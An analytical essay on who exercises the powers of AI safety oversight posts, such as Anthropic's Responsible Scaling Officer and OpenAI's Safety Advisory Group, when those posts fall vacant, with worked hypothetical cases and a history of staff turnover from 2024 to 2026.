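# Who Decides When an AI Safety Oversight Post Is Vacant

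## Safety posts in AI companies and what an empty one leaves undecided

A frontier safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will find, measure and limit the catastrophic risks of its most capable models, and how it will decide whether to keep training a model and whether to release it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks for their own rules. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

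Most of such a document concerns models. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a beginner real help with a biological weapon, describes how it will test for that ability, and lists the safeguards it wants in place before release. A smaller part covers which staff and directors read the test results, which may approve a release, and which check afterwards. A safety post is any role or body with a part in these decisions, whether a single officer or a committee. Officers resign, and companies dismiss them or move them to other work. If a model comes up for release while a post is vacant, someone has to know who makes the decision.

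### Why a framework names people as well as tests

Safety frameworks need officers because the tests are not clear enough for a company to fix a score in advance and release or hold back a model based on the result. When Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. Someone with the authority to reject that argument then has to assess it.

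The other reason is commercial pressure, because people who have spent months on a model want to ship it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that clear roles and independent oversight help stop competition from weakening safety practices. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on governance, and eight of the twelve scored zero on having an executive risk officer.

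Stelling and colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 50% or more for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions, the strongest part of the companies' decision-making. Yet they also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Both findings are probably right, because a company can describe how a decision is normally made without settling who prevails when two people involved disagree, or what happens when one of them is missing. The scores date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework, and they are based on published documents. A company may have internal rules for an empty post that outsiders never see.

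### Five kinds of power, and what a vacancy does to each

A safety post can carry five kinds of power:

- Deciding alone: the safety officer rules on what an unclear clause of the framework means for a particular model.
- Joint approval, a decision that needs the agreement of two or more named people: a release goes ahead only if the chief executive and the safety officer both agree to it.
- Recommending: a review group reads the test results and advises the chief executive to release the model, delay it or add safeguards.
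- Receiving reports of violations: an engineer who believes that the company skipped a required test tells the safety officer.
- Running the work: the safety officer assigns staff and computing time to the tests.

When someone who decides alone leaves a safety post, the decisions stop because nobody else has the authority to make them. This may be hard to notice from inside the company, because engineers who need a ruling on an unclear clause and find nobody to ask will often follow their own reading of it. The work then continues on the basis of a decision that no authorised person made.

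When a safety adviser's post is empty, the chief executive can still decide on schedule, but without the adviser's recommendation. The April 2025 text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly allows the company's leadership to decide without its advisory group. That text may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. The vacancy still matters because a bad decision can look uncontested when there is no adviser to object. A written recommendation against release makes it more awkward for a chief executive to go ahead, and it gives the board something to compare the decision with later.

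Joint approval is the hard case because the outcome depends on how people read the rule. Suppose a release requires the agreement of "the chief executive and the safety officer". On a strict reading, the release cannot go ahead while the safety post is empty, because agreement is impossible. On a loose reading, the rule requires only the consent of whoever currently holds the two posts, so the chief executive's approval is enough. The wording supports both readings. This is a practical question at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together have the final say on the company's risk assessments.

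Lost reports of violations are harder to notice. An engineer writes to an address that nobody reads, and only that engineer is in a position to notice that no reply came. A second recipient solves most of this problem, and Anthropic's framework provides for one. The running of the work suffers even more slowly. The tests planned for this month go ahead as usual, but by the third month nobody has asked for next year's budget or replaced an evaluation that the newest models pass too easily. The next person to make a release decision then has weaker evidence and may not know it.

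A review committee that loses one member can still meet. But if only the chair can settle the committee's view, losing the chair is much like losing a single officer, no matter how many members remain.

A single resignation can do several of these kinds of damage at once, since companies tend to give one post several powers. Outsiders cannot always tell which powers those are. Stelling and colleagues could not establish whether Anthropic's officer belonged to what risk managers call the first line, the people who take decisions, or the second, the people who advise and challenge them. They raised this as a weakness in accountability, but it also matters for vacancies, because nobody can work out whether an officer's departure should stop a release without knowing whether that officer decides or advises.

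### Vacancy, absence and abolition

A post is vacant when it exists but nobody holds it. Vacancy differs from absence, where the holder is temporarily away, and from abolition, where the company removes the post.

Absence is the mildest of these conditions. An officer going on two weeks' leave can name a stand-in beforehand, and colleagues can phone the officer if something urgent comes up. After a resignation, there is no officer left to name a stand-in. A long absence, such as six months of sick leave, can amount to a vacancy in practice because it leaves the same decisions waiting. A sensible rule would set a date after which the company treats the post as empty. If the company abolishes the post, there is no vacancy to fill, but the framework may still assign duties to it. Nobody holds those duties until the company amends the text.

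Vacant and abolished posts are hard to tell apart in a reorganisation, because the company may move the person, rename the post, split its work and create a new post above it, all in the same month. Something like this happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president's role. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role. It seems from these reports that OpenAI was abolishing the post and creating a wider one in its place. Yet in August an OpenAI spokesperson called Saachi Jain "our head of safety", which suggests that the post had been vacant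 and the company had filled it.

The spokesperson was answering a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now in charge of areas such as biological and cyber risk, and the team's former head had moved to a narrower brief. They disagreed over whether the team still existed. The change may have been a good one because, as the article points out, it puts the people who analyse a risk next to the people who build the system. But it does not settle who holds the old powers.

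By September, Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* described two people in nearly the same terms: Amelia Glaese as a vice-president overseeing OpenAI's safety work, and Jain as the person who oversees safety at the company. The descriptions could both be accurate if one reports to the other. But the April 2025 framework gives "the safety organization leader" a role in its oversight, and it is not clear from these reports which of the two that was.

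A company that promises to delay releases while its safety post is vacant can escape the promise by announcing that it has abolished the post. It can also give the title to an executive who is already responsible for releasing models on time, which fills the post but removes the check on releases. A rule about vacancies therefore does little unless it also covers changes to the post itself.

### Who decides now?

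When a safety post is empty, its decisions can fall to a deputy, the chief executive or the board, or they can wait until the company fills the post. A company can settle this in advance with a fallback rule, which sets who, if anyone, exercises the post's powers while it is empty. A stand-in who receives those powers, such as the deputy, is an acting officer, someone who exercises the powers of a post without being its permanent holder. (Companies usually say "interim".) If the powers pass to the head of the organisation, this is called reversion. Under a hold rule, the decision waits until somebody fills the post.

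An invented case shows how much these differ. A developer's framework requires the chief executive and the safety officer to jointly approve every release. The safety officer resigns on 1 June, with immediate effect, and the decision on a new model is due on 11 June. The one troubling test result is that the model gave more help with a dangerous laboratory procedure than its predecessor did. The testers disagree about whether the company's filters would catch enough of that help, and three more weeks of testing would probably resolve the disagreement. The company expects a competitor to launch in mid-June, and the chief executive would like to launch first.

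Under a deputy rule, the deputy safety officer takes over on 1 June and reads a file she already partly knows. The release still needs two people to agree, so the chief executive cannot release the model without her, and she can ask for the three weeks. It is less certain that she will. She may want the permanent job, and if the chief executive makes that appointment, he or she will probably judge her partly on this decision, her first big one. She may also have run the tests that are in dispute, in which case she would be reviewing her own work.

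With reversion, the chief executive holds both halves of the joint approval and can release the model on 11 June without persuading anyone. Nothing in the file has changed since May, when the same release needed a second person's consent. The chief executive may still order the extra testing, but that now depends on temperament. If the safety officer resigned in protest at this release, reversion means that the resignation allows it to go ahead. None of this would apply if the officer had only given advice, since the final decision would always have been the chief executive's.

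The board is better placed to refuse, because directors can overrule a chief executive and do not depend on one for promotion. But they do not know the details of the case. Ten days is a short time to convene, read a technical dispute about filters and form a view, and the people who brief them will mostly be the chief executive's staff. The board could ask an outside expert, or a director with the right background, to review the test results. It could also ask for more time, in which case the board rule would cause a delay much like the one under a hold rule.

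Under a hold rule, the company does not release the model on 11 June. The testers get their three weeks, but only because the search for a new officer happens to take that long. If the file had raised no concerns, the company would still have waited and lost its lead for nothing. The rule also gives the chief executive a strong reason to fill the post quickly, perhaps with someone agreeable. And a hold is cautious only when the pending decision is a release. If the company were deciding on 11 June whether to withdraw a model already in public use, waiting would leave the danger in place, so a hold rule has to allow protective decisions.

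Companies can combine these answers. The deputy might act for thirty days before the board takes over, or the chief executive might handle routine decisions while releases of the most dangerous models wait. A company cannot avoid the question by leaving it out of the framework. If the developer in the example has no fallback rule, the decision is still due on 11 June, and the chief executive will most likely approve the release alone, because the staff already take instructions from the chief executive and the person with the standing to object has left.

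## Anthropic: decisions that need both the chief executive and the safety officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the rules for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The post dates from the first version of the policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund list the appointment of an RSO among that version's procedural commitments. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "maintain the position of RSO" and describes the RSO as a designated member of staff responsible for carrying out the policy. The policy does not name a deputy, provide for an acting RSO or set a time limit for filling the post. It also does not specify who designates the RSO or include a promise to tell the public when the officer changes.

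### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and says the RSO may have others. The policy also gives someone else a part in some of the six, but not all.

| The RSO's duty | Who else has a part in it | What happens if the post is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing updates to the policy | The chief executive, jointly | On a strict reading, no proposal can reach the board |
| Approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models | The chief executive, for plans that follow from a risk assessment | Approval stops, or the chief executive gives it alone |
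| Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy | Nobody | Contracts wait, or go through without review |
| Overseeing the policy's implementation, including resources | Nobody | Work carries on at first, then slips |
| Receiving and addressing reports of violations | At least one executive who does not report to the RSO | Reports still reach someone |
| Making judgement calls on what the policy means | Nobody | Staff wait for an answer or supply their own |

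The RSO checks major contracts, such as partnerships to deploy Claude, so even a short vacancy could do lasting damage. If Anthropic signs one while nobody is checking, the next RSO may discover that the company has promised a customer something that conflicts with the policy, and the contract will still be binding.

Poor oversight takes longer to show. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second report about its own risks, mentions an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time. Nothing suggests that the RSO's post was empty during those months, so a vacancy probably did not cause the gap. But a similar gap could presumably last even longer with no officer in charge.

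The judgement calls can be important too, as a problem of interpretation in November 2026 shows. The policy contains a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic can count as met if AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that this is compatible with Anthropic's safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which the company judged that the model itself had not met the threshold.

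A finding about a particular model may, however, have different consequences from one about the company's overall progress. Anthropic must get outside review of a risk assessment when it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the assessment. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. A finding about the company's overall progress probably doesn't count, because the definition concerns a particular model, but under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) makes that ruling.

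### Who has held the post

Anthropic has changed its RSO at least once without any visible gap. In October 2024, according to the technology news site AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish stayed at Anthropic as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could ask him about anything left unfinished. Because this handover was planned, it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would cope with a sudden resignation. The company was also hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the daily work. That person would be a natural stand-in, but version 3.4 does not mention the job.

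It is not clear who the RSO is now, because the policy does not name the officer. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted a 5 November statement in which McCandlish said he leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He did not call himself the RSO, and Kaplan may still hold the post. Outsiders could easily miss a vacancy when the officer is this hard to identify.

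Kaplan and McCandlish have more standing in the company than an ordinary employee. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a company of their own, in which each continuing founder has one vote. Kaplan has about 242 million shares and McCandlish about 243 million, almost as many as chief executive Dario Amodei's 245 million. A co-founder who disagrees with Amodei therefore has less to fear than a deputy hoping for the permanent job. But the co-founders also stand to gain more money if a release goes well.

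### Where Anthropic wrote "and" and where it wrote "or"

Anthropic's main public assessment of its models is the Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues criticise it before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company.

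By contrast, a Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust judges that it leaves out what a reader would need to assess its conclusions. If the RSO's post is vacant, any of the other three can still make that judgement. Since version 3.2, which took effect in April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, whether or not there is an RSO.

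Violation reports still reach their other recipient while the post is vacant, and the board receives quarterly updates on them. If nobody were investigating the reports, directors could notice within about three months.

The rule for policy changes is more awkward because the chief executive and the RSO must propose changes together. If the RSO has left, even adding a sentence that names a stand-in seems to require the RSO. The policy lets the board approve a proposal but not make one.

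The directors could presumably get around this, because the policy is voluntary and a board can normally overrule company policies. But Anthropic would then be breaking its published procedure to fix it, which could matter legally where the law requires developers to follow their published frameworks. Adding the sentence while someone holds the post would be far easier. Anthropic amended the policy four times between the end of February and early July 2026, and none of those changes dealt with a vacancy.

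### Three readings of an empty post

Anthropic's policy on joint approval can be read in three ways when the RSO post is vacant. On a strict reading, nothing that needs joint approval can be approved until a successor arrives. On a loose reading, the chief executive can approve it alone. On the third reading, the company has to designate an acting RSO at once.

The wording suggests that a vacancy blocks approval, rather than leaving the chief executive to approve alone. Anthropic wrote "or" where it wanted any one of several people to be able to act, so "and" presumably means both. For one kind of Risk Report, the policy also requires approval from the board and the trust "rather than just the CEO and RSO", which makes most sense if both officers normally have to approve. The drawback of this reading is that Anthropic may have to miss its promised deadline for a Risk Report if approval has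 to wait for a new RSO.

The best argument for letting the chief executive approve alone is that a voluntary policy is not a statute. It describes who normally signs, and it was probably not meant to freeze the company because one employee resigned. But if "the CEO and RSO" means whichever of them is in post, then the RSO could also approve Risk Reports and release plans alone whenever Anthropic had no chief executive. I doubt that Anthropic's board would accept that. The argument therefore depends on an assumption that is not in the policy, which is that a chief executive holds any power that nobody else is there to use.

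The effect of a vacancy depends on whether the safety officer has a veto or must give approval. If the officer only had a veto, a plan would go ahead unless the officer objected, so a vacancy would remove the obstacle. If a plan needs the officer's approval, it cannot go ahead until the officer agrees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the February version of the policy as creating "veto points" for several people and bodies, and lists a "CSO", the chief executive, the board and the trust (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic itself uses the word "approval", which again counts against the chief executive acting alone.

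On the third reading, the promise to maintain the position means keeping it filled. A post left empty for months would still exist on paper, but the promise would mean little if that satisfied it. Anthropic could fill the post quickly, because the only stated qualification is to be a designated member of staff. The policy has no separate category of acting officer, so a stand-in would be the RSO, with all six duties, until someone else took over. This seems the best reading because it is the only one that lets Anthropic keep its promises about both approval and timing.

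The weakness of this arrangement is that the policy does not say who designates the RSO. The chief executive would probably do it, and so would choose the one person whose agreement he needs. The policy does not require the board or the trust to confirm the choice.

No clause expressly forbids Amodei from designating himself as RSO. But staff must be able to report violations to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and in most companies every executive reports to the chief executive, directly or indirectly. Anthropic would need an executive who answers only to the board, as some heads of internal audit do, or it could argue that "report to" covers only direct reports. An executive two levels down would then qualify, but that executive's career would still depend on Amodei, whom the report might concern.

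The approval procedure is also written for two people, since staff send each Risk Report to "the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer". If Amodei held both posts, approval would need only his agreement.

Anthropic may have a rule in another document about who stands in for the RSO. It has a separate policy on reporting violations, and in March 2026 it published an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. Its summary of the update does not mention a stand-in for the RSO. A separate compliance framework covers SB 53, California's AI safety law, and could assign responsibilities of its own. But a stand-in named there for a legal duty would not necessarily be able to approve a Risk Report under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

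### A Risk Report that falls due during a vacancy

Suppose Anthropic published its last Risk Report on 1 March, so the next is due by 1 September. The RSO leaves on 1 August, and a permanent successor starts on 30 September. The draft report is ready in mid-August.

If the vacancy blocks approval, Anthropic cannot publish the report before 30 September, 29 days late. It would probably take longer, because the new RSO has to read the report first, and the August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. If the reading takes two weeks, publication moves to 14 October.

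By then the draft is also out of date. Each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. A report published on 1 September can use a coverage date as early as 2 August, but one published on 14 October must use 14 September or later. Staff would have to add every model Anthropic had publicly released in the meantime, and the new RSO would have to read those additions too.

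A late Risk Report does not by itself stop releases, because Anthropic publishes these reports on a separate schedule, not with each new model. But the RSO also approves "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. If nobody else can approve them, those decisions wait for the full 60 days of the vacancy. The policy does not define which decisions are relevant, and the RSO would normally decide that.

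If the chief executive can approve alone, the report appears on 1 September. The public would see a complete document, published on time, and might never learn that only one person had approved it. The policy requires Anthropic to send the decision to the board and the trust promptly after approval, so they would learn of it only then. An outside reviewer, who checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, ought to notice the missing approval too, perhaps many months later.

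With an acting RSO in place from 1 August, the report can also appear on time with two people's approval. The acting RSO would have a month to follow the drafting and ask for changes. If Anthropic waits until 25 August to designate someone, that person would have only a week to do this, so their approval would be a weaker check on the report.

A careful reader can disagree with the company's view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A stand-in would have to understand the evidence well enough to take a position on such disagreements.

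All this is much easier if the RSO gives notice. Anthropic may publish a report as early as three months after the last one, so in this example the outgoing officer could approve the next report in July. The policy does not require the officer to still be in post when it is published.

Anthropic's 2026 timetable left little room for a vacancy. The company published its first Risk Report in February and its second on 14 August, according to ai.rud.is. If the first came out with the rewritten policy on 24 February, the six months allowed between reports would have ended ten days after the second appeared. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. A vacancy could delay a Risk Report by weeks, and the report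 would still lack the required approval even if the interval were longer.

### When the board and the trust must also approve

A Risk Report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. The argument is that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but Anthropic's own models add relatively little to it, given what competitors are already doing. Because this argument is convenient for a company that wants to release a model, there is good reason to have people outside management review it.

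The extra approvals, from the board and the trust, do not clearly make up for a missing RSO. Anthropic requires them "rather than just" those of the chief executive and the RSO, so the natural reading is that all four must approve. On a strict reading, the report remains blocked even if every director and trustee supports it. In practice, though, approval by the board and the trust would be a much better substitute for the RSO's signature than the chief executive's approval alone, and Anthropic is free to ask for it during a vacancy even when the policy does not require it.

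The board has directors who could take on the work. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role of its own, and a single resignation could leave it with one member.

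The trust may have a vacancy of its own. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee with a background in law and international affairs, left in August 2026, and it is not clear whether the remaining trustees have replaced him. Anthropic had already announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, by late July. Financial Express reports that the revised prospectus describes the trust as "intended to have" five trustees, which leaves open how many it has now.

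One empty seat is unlikely to stop the trust from acting, although that depends on its voting rules, and the Responsible Scaling Policy does not set a quorum. If approval takes a simple majority, three of the four remaining trustees would have to agree, whether the majority is of the trustees in office or of all five seats. After a second vacancy, approval would take two of the three remaining trustees if the majority is of those in office, but all three if it is of all five seats. If the trust could not reach a decision, this would delay both the Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk and Anthropic's selection of outside reviewers, since both need the trust's approval.

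Amodei cannot fill an empty trustee seat himself, as he probably could with the RSO post. The remaining trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, and Anthropic says that trustees have no financial stake in it. This makes it much less likely that a stand-in will be picked to approve a particular release, but a seat can stay empty until the other trustees agree on a successor.

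## OpenAI: final decisions by the chief executive, and the vacancies of 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 leaves all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which means "the CEO or a person designated by them". OpenAI has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that the chief executive and a safety officer must both approve. As long as OpenAI has a chief executive, it can release a model no matter which of its safety posts is empty.

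OpenAI's head of preparedness led the work on catastrophic risks, and its head of safety systems had a wider job that included training models to behave well. At least four people left these two posts between the start of 2024 and July 2026, and one post then stayed empty for more than nine months. The board had also dismissed the chief executive in November 2023.

### What the advisory group decides and what it only recommends

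The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. Before a release, staff send it a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, the SAG also reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes the planned protections and how well they work. The SAG then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. The chief executive accepts or rejects the recommendation and accepts whatever risk remains.

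The SAG settles a few questions itself. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG makes "the final determination". It also approves threat models, which are accounts of how a particular ability could lead to severe harm.

| Question | The SAG's part | Who has the final say | If the SAG cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this model? (unclear cases) | Decides | The SAG | Unsettled; the chief executive probably decides |
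| Is this threat model sound? | Approves | The SAG | Unsettled in the same way |
| Has the model crossed a threshold? | Assesses and recommends | The chief executive | The chief executive decides without the assessment |
| Are the safeguards good enough for release? | Assesses and recommends | The chief executive | The chief executive decides without the assessment |
| Should the framework change? | Reviews and recommends | The chief executive | The chief executive decides without the review |
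| Who sits on the SAG, and who chairs it? | None | The chief executive | The chief executive appoints new members |

Whether the framework covers a model can matter a lot, because a model outside it skips all the later steps. OpenAI made a similar judgement in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The company told TechCrunch this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Needing a published report is slightly different from being covered by the framework, but in both cases how OpenAI classifies a model can determine how much scrutiny it gets.

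The SAG's power over coverage probably would not survive a vacancy. OpenAI adds, "for the avoidance of doubt", that its leadership can also make decisions without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by never finishing its review. The sentence has no exceptions. A lawyer might argue that the specific rule on coverage overrides this general one, so only the SAG can decide, but then nobody could settle an unclear case while the group was empty. OpenAI could solve this by treating every unclear model as covered until the SAG can meet, though it has not written that down.

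The filibuster clause prevents a few employees from stopping a release just by asking for more evidence, without arguing that the model is dangerous. It also lets the chief executive withdraw a dangerous model at night without calling a meeting. The present wording lets the chief executive act without waiting for the SAG, but OpenAI could have kept both advantages by giving the SAG a deadline, after which the chief executive may act alone.

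The full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may demand reports and review decisions, but not reverse them. Reversal works reasonably well for a model on OpenAI's own computers, because the company can cut off access. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people could have copied them before the board met.

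The SSC has also had high turnover. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Obsolete reported, its members included Altman and five senior staff. By April 2025, only two of the five still had the same or similar jobs. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Altman's departure made the committee more useful during a vacancy, since he would otherwise have helped review decisions he had made without advice.

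### Why the decision goes ahead anyway

In the hypothetical case of the officer who resigns ten days before a release, OpenAI's chief executive could still decide on time because the SAG mostly advises. The chief executive would lose only the officer's advice, though that advice might have been valuable.

A single departure from the SAG changes little, because OpenAI sets no minimum size for the group and no quorum. Losing the chair is more serious, because the chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG" and works with the chief executive when a risk suddenly gets worse. The chief executive can appoint a new chair the same day without asking the board. This keeps the vacancy short, but it also lets a chief executive who expects a negative recommendation choose the person who will settle the group's view.

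The SAG can become empty without a resignation if the chief executive is slow to make appointments, because members serve for one year and OpenAI does not provide for them to stay on until someone replaces them. OpenAI chose short terms to combine experience with fresh views, but they also let a chief executive remove a difficult member without dismissing anyone. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because the framework does not list the members.

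An empty SAG also leaves less of a record. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the group and the reasons for its decisions, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation. If the SAG never considered a model, there is no recommendation to summarize. OpenAI still promises to publish its reasons for going ahead with a major release, but employees reading them would have no sign that the usual reviewers had been missing.

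Vacancies weaken two parts of the framework less. Any employee can report a possible violation through a separate company policy, and the framework does not make one officer the only recipient. OpenAI also commits to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, the higher of its two danger levels, until it has specified safeguards that are strong enough. This hold rule depends on unfinished work, so it applies whether or not anyone has resigned. But the chief executive again decides whether the safeguards are strong enough to end the halt, and with no safety advisers in post, it might end too soon.

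### How the 2025 text made vacancies easier to live with

The first version of the framework, a beta dated 18 December 2023, already named "the CEO or a person designated by them" as the "default decision-maker" and included the sentence about filibusters (OpenAI, 2023). But it gave other people more responsibilities surrounding that decision.

Under the earlier version, the chief executive was to appoint the SAG in consultation with the board, "as is common for important roles in general", and the board was to receive documents without having to ask for them. The 2025 version omits the words about consultation and gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and the power to require reports. Directors who have to ask for a report need to know that something is wrong. If the SAG's chair left and nobody told the board, directors would have had a better chance under the older rule of noticing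 that the usual papers had stopped.

The largest change is that the 2025 framework no longer assigns duties to a Preparedness team. Under the 2023 framework, the team had to run the evaluations, write a monthly report for the SAG, the chief executive and the board, and ask for an urgent review when a risk developed quickly. The sentence about urgent reviews now begins "we can request", and "we" could mean anyone at the company. OpenAI could therefore leave the team without a head, or have no such team, and still comply with the framework.

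The company had just reorganised its safety staff and probably wrote the new text to match, though the change could also have been a deliberate weakening. Either way, the text assigns the duty to "we", so the duty still has a formal holder when a post is vacant.

OpenAI also gave up its yearly safety drills. In 2023 it wanted the SAG to call for these practice emergencies, partly to work out "what default organizational response might look like". A drill would be an easy way to find out whether staff know whom to contact when the head of preparedness has left. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework replaces drills with continuous red-teaming, in which people attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably better at finding faults in a model, but it does not test the chain of command.

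OpenAI may be preparing a third version of the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company promised to "evolve" the framework so that its safeguards cover training as well as release. The announcement does not mention posts or stand-ins. OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom page lists no revised framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the company's protections at each stage from research to release, including sandboxing and monitoring. It is unclear whether a revision appeared at another time, so the April 2025 rules may still apply.

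### A second framework, with companies in place of officers

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice.

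These duties always have a holder because they belong to a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, which cannot resign. This tells a regulator whom to pursue, but an engineer with a question about a test result still needs someone at the company to answer it. The document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a release, and has no rule of its own for a vacant post.

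The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees the largest risks for EU purposes, so a second group of directors remains in place when a safety officer in San Francisco leaves. But the framework does not specify whether these directors could stop a release that the chief executive had approved.

The rule for changing this document still works when posts are vacant. The SAG, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel "or executive leadership" may propose an update, so five possible proposers would remain if both safety heads were gone. At Anthropic, the absence of one officer seems to block any change to the policy. The drawback of OpenAI's approach is that management can also change the rules while the people most likely to object are missing. Important changes go to the SSC and the Irish board, though,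 and OpenAI promises to publish them with reasons within 30 days.

Another phrase in the document could make the SAG's advice optional. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the recommendations of the SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". If "as available" applies to the SAG as well as the outside experts, OpenAI can write its justification without the SAG's advice when the SAG has no members. The phrase could instead apply only to the outside experts, which would require the SAG to contribute every time, but the first reading fits better with the filibuster clause.

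### More than nine months without a head of preparedness

The vacancies below the chief executive differed a great deal in length, and in how openly OpenAI dealt with them.

| When | Post | What happened | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Head of preparedness | Aleksander Mądry moved to other work; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over | None |
| 2024 | Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng | None |
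| Late March 2025 | Head of preparedness | Candela moved to other work; several teams shared the job | More than nine months |
| July 2026 | Head of safety systems | Heidecke left; Saachi Jain became interim head | None |
| End of July 2026 | Head of preparedness | The holder moved to a narrower role | Disputed, because OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, a change OpenAI did not announce. In what looks like a smooth handover, Candela took over the team and Tejal Patwardhan ran its daily work. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. If this one opinion is right, much of the influence was Mądry's own, and filling the post quickly would not have restored it.

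Candela wrote on LinkedIn in mid-April 2025 that he had become an intern on a healthcare team three weeks earlier, so the vacancy began around 24 March. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had spread the preparedness work over several teams. The company began a public search for a new head only in December 2025 and hired one in 2026.

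For most of that time, an outsider could not have told whether the post was vacant or abolished. OpenAI's explanation in April suggested that the post had been abolished, because it described a new way of dividing the work and mentioned no interim head. The search in December showed that the company wanted the post after all. Its plans may have changed, perhaps because the shared arrangement did not work well or the work had grown.

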